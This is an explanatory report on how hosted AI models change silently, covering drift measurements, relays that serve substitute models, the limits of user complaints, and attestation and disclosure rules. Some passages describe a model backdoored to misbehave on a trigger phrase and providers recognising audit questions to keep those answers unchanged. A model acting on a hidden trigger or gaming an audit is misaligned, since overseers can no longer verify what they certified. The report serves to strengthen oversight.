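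The fall in working code had a simpler cause, which was that the June version put formatting marks around its code, and these stopped it from running. The marks were probably there so that a chat window would display the code neatly. Once the researchers removed them, the share of correct solutions was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and pointed out that such a change can disrupt people's work as badly as a real decline. The study shows how much one update can change, but it can't show how often a service changes silently, because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots in its API.

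### Repeated measurements since then

Any comparison over time needs a measure of how much a model's answers vary between runs of the same version. For GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues found that 2.8% of survey answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, compared with 27% between the March and June versions. Many later studies lack such a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviewed several and found that none gave the smallest change it could detect.

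One study in that review tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can switch that name to a newer version at any time, so a model change could plausibly explain the reversal.

A model name that includes a date is supposed to always refer to the same version, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reported a change there too. It used the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024 to evaluate the work of AI agents. In all eight runs in May 2026, the evaluator's preferences measurably influenced the agents. In eight identical runs in June, the measured influence was exactly zero. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but a fault in the experiment's software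 could also produce zero in every run, for example if the software could no longer read the evaluator's answers.

Two other studies followed the same dated version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detected no change in it from June to December 2025. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) gave it the same physics task repeatedly. The model averaged 63.2%, but its scores varied with the hour and day of the week. Someone who compared a Monday morning with a Friday evening could therefore find a difference even if the model hadn't changed, though probably a less stark one than in the evaluator study.

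A change can also affect only part of a model's behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measure of bias had halved under a fixed model name while a related measure stayed the same. The model had reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but it did so in every run of the setup that the researchers later used to recover the June behaviour. They concluded that fixing a model's weights does not fix its behaviour.

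Other apparent changes are smaller or have a known cause. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025), GPT-4o's solutions from two dates six weeks apart differed clearly on only one problem. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months and found one sudden jump in error, which it traced to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024.

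Drift can also be smaller than the differences between models. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several models to score the same presidential actions over 25 days. By the end, the scores of four setups using Gemini and Claude models had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any one day, the same setups differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Some of the movement came from chance or from shuffling the questions.

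These cases show that changes happen, but not how often. Researchers who repeat a measurement and find nothing have less reason to publish it.

### Companies' own APIs and hosts of open models

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tracked 189 endpoints. Grouping them by who runs the service gives a better estimate. "Years tracked" is the total tracking time for all endpoints in a group.

| Who runs the endpoints | Endpoints | Years tracked | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
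|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosts of open models | 151 | 31.4 | 34 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft's Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, serving their own models | 34 | 9.8 | 1 | 0.1 |

Endpoints run by services that host open models each changed about once a year, roughly ten times as often as endpoints run by a model's own developer. The rate for developers is very uncertain because it is based on a single change, in xAI's Grok 4. If changes occur independently, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6 a year per endpoint. The sample also includes no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google.

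The researchers probably missed small changes, because an alarm required a jump at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. Using a different test, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes, or 2.4 per endpoint per year. Two of these affected the same DeepSeek model at two hosts. A third host had publicly redirected that model to a newer version in January 2026, so the other two may have done the same without announcing it.

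The same observer might instead judge each month whether the model has changed, noticing 70% of changes and raising a false alarm in 20% of months without a change. At 1.1 changes a year, there is about a 9% chance of a change in any given month, and about a quarter of the observer's reports will be correct. At 0.1 changes a year, only about 3% will be correct. Both shares of correct reports are overestimates, because many of the changes that software detects are too small for a person to notice.

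The model a host serves can also differ from its label even if it never changes. In the 2024 audit of Llama models, 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers unlike those from Meta's published weights.

### How many relays fail a check

Three recent studies have audited relays. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", relays that sell access to models like GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer it. These relays use their own accounts and don't document where they send requests. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

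Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few chosen questions. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly reported a mismatch for genuine ones 3% of the time. If that rate holds for these services, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches should be an error.

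In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten relays with a system called GateScope. It sends the model 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and requires it to list its reasoning steps. A classifier for each model then uses features such as whether the answer is right and the number and length of the steps. The classifiers attributed 96% to 98% of answers from the official APIs to the right model.

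The main results cover 31 pairings of a relay with one of four models. In 11 pairings, at least 90% of answers passed as the advertised model. In four, fewer than half did, and the lowest share was 13%, for one relay's GPT-5. If a relay sometimes serves the genuine model and its substitute never passes, a 48% share would mean that about half of the answers came from the substitute. But a system prompt that slightly altered every answer could produce the same share.

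GateScope also found signs that some relays drop parts of a conversation. In five long conversations through the official service, GPT-4o passed all 15 checks of whether it remembered earlier details, but through one relay it passed only six.

The most recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's. The comparison flagged at least one model at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more.

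The gap between the relays' scores and the official models' scores varied widely. One cheap relay's Claude Opus 5 got 41% of answers right, while the official model got 100%. Another relay was flagged because its GPT-6 Astra scored 94% instead of 99%. Both relays count equally toward the total of seven.

### What a failed check means

Wu and colleagues warn that a flag does not identify the model that a relay served. Different instructions, refusals, reasoning settings or stored answers can also lower accuracy. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5's correct answers rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

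For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. They could have added a long system prompt, although they might also have counted tokens differently. All five were among the six relays that failed the accuracy test both times the researchers ran it. Much of what looks like model substitution could therefore be a configuration change, or the relays could be changing both the model and the configuration.

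Some of the 11 failures in the shadow API study may be errors, because fingerprinting tools often confuse closely related models. Seven of the 11 matched another model from the same developer, and four of those seven matched a larger or newer one, which a relay's operator would have little reason to substitute.

Only four failures pointed to a different developer, and two of those are doubtful. In the doubtful cases, GPT-5 as sold by two services matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. But its scores on a difficult mathematics test were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official ones, and Zhang and colleagues would expect a much larger gap from such a model. The services may have altered GPT-5's answers in some other way, or used a model not on the tool's list.

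A relay can also pass an identity check and still give worse answers. All three shadow APIs appeared to serve the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored about 37% on medical questions through them, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced its reasoning. The three scores were almost identical, so the services might also share a supplier or have had the same technical problem with the test.

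Passing an accuracy test is also weak evidence that a relay uses only the model it advertises. Wu and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, into answers from GPT-6 Astra. The test detected the substitution only 4% of the time when a quarter of the answers came from Luna, and 78% of the time when half did. The true rate of substitution among relays could therefore be lower than the share that failed, if configuration changes caused many of the failures, or higher, if relays often mix in a closely related model.

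### Price and time

A low price is weak evidence that a relay's model differs from its label. If price made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The relays were not a random sample, and the researchers added more cheap ones after an early trial. A stricter count gave p = 0.02, but the researchers added it after the first result missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and they don't treat it as stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

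A result can also go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues retested 35 pairs of relay and model 11 to 18 days later. Nine pairs failed both tests, 19 passed both, five failed only the first, and two failed only the second. Three of the five that failed only the first test had been only slightly worse than the official model, so chance could explain the change. The other two had been 18 and 24 percentage points worse, and those gaps almost vanished.

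By contrast, one relay that charged the official price got worse. Its GPT-6 Astra matched the official model in the first round but was 25 points worse in the second. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others to the same question were correct. A customer would see this pattern if the relay had begun sending some requests to an older model.

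### Someone using a company's own app

None of the tracking or relay studies tested a company's own chat app. The relay results are a poor guide to these apps, because OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have to buy its own model from someone else and has more to lose if customers catch it cheating. The low rate for developers' own APIs doesn't carry over to apps either, because an app can change while the API stays the same, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026.

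*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Tests of xAI's API would not have detected a prompt that existed only on X.

Together with the nine confirmed changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, that makes 12 admitted changes at three companies in less than a year and a half. Many of the 12 affected a small share of users or lasted a few days, so the total is of little use for estimating the chance that a particular person encountered one in a particular week.

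Nine of the 12 did not change the model's weights. But current rules for AI companies focus mainly on the model itself, as *Silent Updates* (2026) notes. The rules are therefore unlikely to produce the missing figures on how often apps change.

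## Can oversight rely on users noticing?

Safety tests describe an AI system as it was when tested. If the system changes afterwards, someone has to notice before anyone can decide whether to retest it. Users could be the ones to notice, since there are many of them and they already use the product.

### Users as an alarm

Users have caught faults that companies' own tests missed, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's break. They use products in ways testers don't think of, and they don't need the company's permission.

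A single user's report is very weak evidence that a model has changed. In the face-recognition experiment, people detected changes no better than chance, and users who correctly sensed a difference have often blamed the wrong cause. Large numbers of complaints are more informative, but they can take weeks to build up, as they did after Anthropic's routing error in August 2025.

False alarms also take a lot of work to investigate. A team of OpenAI engineers spent a week on the Codex complaints, and a regulator without OpenAI's records would have had more trouble.

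A wave of complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a lack of them is reassuring only if a dangerous change would show up in ordinary conversations.

### Changes that ordinary use doesn't reveal

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because it affected conversations on almost any subject. But many safety properties concern requests that hardly anyone makes. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a request for dangerous help, and an update lowers the model's refusal rate for these requests from 99% to 90%. Someone who has ten conversations a day and makes such requests at the average rate would make one about every three years. The update would lead to one extra harmful answer for them about every 30 years.

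Users as a group would not notice the change either. In 100,000 conversations a day, the number of harmful answers would rise from one every ten days to one a day. Even if everyone who got one complained, nobody could see the increase in a daily total of about 1,000 complaints, which varies by about 30 from day to day by chance. But an auditor who sent about 100 dangerous requests before the update and 100 after it would have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

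A small number of people make most of the dangerous requests. They might notice a weaker safeguard immediately, but they have no reason to complain about getting what they asked for. People do complain when safeguards get stricter, as they did about the rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex. Relying on complaints therefore biases oversight in favour of changes that make a model less cautious.

The public can notice dangerous behaviour when its results are visible to other people. In late December 2025, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and US attorneys general from both parties demanded that xAI fix the problem. But these responses came only after Grok had produced such images, and it is not known whether a silent change to the model was responsible.

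Altered models can also seem normal in everyday use. The best evidence comes from Cai and colleagues, whose trained classifiers could not distinguish quantized copies from the originals. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored higher than the original, 33.2% compared with 29.6%. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization or extra training might accidentally affect a model's safety, but they didn't test whether it does.

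Deliberate tampering could be even harder to notice. Someone with access to the weights might train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Users would see nothing unusual until somebody typed the phrase. A test of log probabilities might detect that the weights had changed, but it would not reveal the phrase.

### What a safety finding refers to

If users can't be relied on to notice such changes, auditors need another way to tell whether their findings still apply. In a security report on ordinary software, auditors can identify the exact file they examined by its *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, which shows that the report no longer applies.

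A report on a hosted AI system usually gives only the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis treat the name as an identifier *i* that leads to some configuration *s*, meaning the weights together with the system prompt, filters, settings, software and hardware. Which configuration it leads to can depend on the context *c*, such as the date, the region or the type of account. The name is *stable* over a set of contexts *C* if

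$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Here *r* is whatever turns the name into a running system. If the name is not stable, an auditor's finding can be true of the system they tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again and check the result.

If an auditor certifies a model in May and the company changes its filters in June, the certificate may describe a system that no longer exists, even though the product's name is the same. Without a way to detect the change, the auditor must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later answer as coming from an untested system. The problem can arise as soon as a model is released, because auditors often test it beforehand and can't confirm that the public gets the same version. After the Grok reports, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had released as a fix.

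Not every change affects every finding about a model. Ristea and Mavroudis count a model name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. For example, switching to a faster chip need not invalidate a test of how the model handles dangerous requests. But someone has to decide which changes are material, and usually only the provider knows what has changed.

### OpenAI's backend codes

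The most detailed information OpenAI gives developers about the system behind a model name is the code on answers from its older interface. To test whether these codes could identify a system, Ristea and Mavroudis ran a two-month survey, sending every request from one American account. They kept the temperature at zero and fixed the *seed*, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. They sent 11,600 requests to each model name, in rounds of 100.

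| Model name | Share of answers with the commonest code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, no date | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 version | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, no date | 7.2% | 223 |

The codes varied even for model names that included a date. For the steadiest of these, two randomly chosen answers from the two months would have different codes at least 81% of the time. An auditor who recorded the code during a test would therefore usually see a different one on the next request.

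The codes can help identify a model's version. Different dated versions of GPT-4o had no codes in common, while the undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, the version OpenAI says it pointed to. A code from the wrong version's list would be a warning sign, as long as the provider reports its codes honestly.

Because the requests were identical, the variation must come from OpenAI's side, but it could reflect new software or a different group of servers rather than a change in the model's behaviour. The survey counted codes and did not compare the answers. Researchers who tracked log probabilities at 19 of OpenAI's own endpoints in 2025 found no lasting changes, although their method treated constant small variations as normal. The evidence supports Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that the codes can't serve as a stable reference, but not their treatment of each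 code as a distinct state of the system that matters for safety.

OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't provide it at all.

### Dated versions, change logs and notices

Dated versions are still useful. For example, they let researchers directly compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. But outsiders cannot confirm that the system behind a dated name has stayed the same. Dated versions also help developers more than people using a chat app, where the company chooses the version.

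A change log would cover more, including system prompts and reasoning effort, but a company can describe only the effects it knows about. Four of the nine confirmed changes at OpenAI and Anthropic were bugs, so the companies would not have logged them as declines in quality. A list of change dates without descriptions could still have helped outsiders connect the jump in complaints about Claude on 29 August 2025 with the traffic change Anthropic made that day.

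Notices work best when a request goes to another model, as when Claude Fable 5 passes a question to an Opus model, because the company knows about the switch and can disclose it next to the answer. But users can't learn from a routing notice whether the company has changed the system prompt or retrained the weights, and all of these measures depend on the company's honesty.

### Monitoring from outside

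Outside monitors can check a service without relying on what the provider discloses. An auditor can run one of the more sensitive statistical tests every hour for a few dollars a year. The test can't determine whether a change affects safety, but the auditor can use it to decide when to repeat the slower and more expensive safety tests.

A provider might recognise an auditor's test questions and keep its answers to them the same. To catch this, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the questions into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set, which the auditor regularly replaces. If answers to the private questions change but answers to the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the test. The auditor should also vary the accounts, locations and patterns of use to avoid being recognised.

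Safety questions are hard to disguise because they deliberately ask about dangerous topics. For example, OpenAI sends suspicious Codex requests to an older model, so an auditor who asks about hacking may test GPT-5.2 by mistake. The auditor needs to record which model answered each question, and has to trust the provider's label to identify it.

Ristea and Mavroudis regard outside monitoring as suitable for detecting unintended changes. For a provider determined to hide one, they recommend attestation.

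### Signed evidence from the hardware

Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The provider loads the software and the model's weights into it. The hardware then signs a report identifying what the provider loaded and links the report to a key that signs each answer. The user's software checks both signatures.

Suppose an auditor tests a system and records the code *7f3a* from its report. If a later answer comes with a valid report showing *7f3a*, the audited system produced it. A different code, such as *91c0*, means something has changed. A company can therefore prove which model it runs without revealing its weights. Users need a trustworthy source for the right code and a program to check it, preferably one the provider didn't write.

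Attestation detects changes only in the parts of the system its report covers, and it doesn't show whether a changed system is still safe. A report on the weights alone would have missed six of the nine confirmed changes. A report on the whole configuration would detect all kinds of changes, but routine software updates would also produce a new code, and an auditor would have to decide each time whether the new system was close enough to the old one.

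Running a model this way makes it slower. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 3 8B, and Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured it for two other models in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Each team used a single Nvidia H100 chip.

| Model and load | Longer wait for the first token | Drop in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one request at a time | 9% | 15% |
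| Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at once | 16% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B, 10 requests a second | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B, 5 requests a second | 28% | 17% |

To handle the same traffic, a provider would need about 18% more chips for Mistral and 21% more for Qwen. The performance loss matters most to providers when their servers are busy, and the studies disagree about how large it is then. Cai and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, reported a 4% to 8% loss that shrank as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200 chip. But when Wang and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests, throughput stayed 10% to 17% lower. All the models in the table fit on one chip. The largest models need many, and the extra communication between chips could increase the loss.

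Attestation still requires users to trust the company that made the chip, and to trust the provider to have set the system up correctly. SecurityWeek reports that researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can undermine the evidence. This is a serious weakness when the servers belong to the provider that users want to check.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* could avoid relying on the hardware. They prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. Cai and colleagues note that these proofs are still very slow for large models.

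### What companies must disclose

Attestation depends on providers choosing to offer it, so legal disclosure requirements matter. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, as of July 2026, does not require companies to tell people which model is answering or that it has changed.

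According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents up to date, show them to the authorities on request, and give other information to companies that build products on the model. It does not require providers to give ordinary users either the documents or this other information.

An update doesn't usually count as a new model, either. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, even after release. An earlier draft had left open whether a provider's own modifications could create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the final guidelines, a retrained model like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would still legally be the same model. This helps oversight because the provider's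 duties continue after each update.

When another company modifies the model, the test is instead whether the modification used at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that much smaller amounts of extra training have already changed what models can do.

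The strictest European rules are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign it must keep a report on each model's risks. If a deliberate change would seriously undermine the case that those risks are acceptable, the company must reassess them and update the report before releasing the change. It must normally send the update, including a dated change log, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

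According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can choose another way to comply with the Act, and the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires more public disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on their website when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks.

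The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. It requires companies to justify changes to the safety framework, not to the model, though Ristea and Mavroudis write that companies must justify substantial modifications. Companies also don't have to notify individual users.

Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, but a suspicion that a chatbot has changed without notice would not qualify. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe.

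### Reasons for staying silent

Companies have legitimate reasons for not announcing every change in advance. If a model is giving dangerous advice, waiting to inform users would prolong the danger. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night it recognised the flattery problem. But urgency only justifies acting first, because the company can still explain the change a few days later, as OpenAI did.

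Experiments can also give a company reason not to tell users which version they have. If it gives two groups different versions and compares their ratings, telling them could distort the results, since labels alone affect how people judge a model. The company could instead tell everyone that it runs such experiments and publish the dates and details of each one when it ends. Until then, auditors would need to know that two systems share one name.

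Keeping a safeguard secret can also make it harder to probe, but that only justifies withholding the details from the public, since regulators can receive them in confidence.

Users would also stop reading notices if there were too many. If OpenAI had announced every new code that Ristea and Mavroudis saw for gpt-4.1, developers would have received nearly four notices a day. Even rare notices may have little effect. When Anthropic told Claude Code users how to restore the higher reasoning effort, most did not change the setting.

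A company could avoid most of this by attaching a version number to every answer and updating it whenever any part of the system changed. It would notify users directly only about major changes and list the rest in a public log. Most people would never look at the number, but anyone who saved a harmful answer would also have a record of which system produced it. Investigators could have used such a record in the Grok case.
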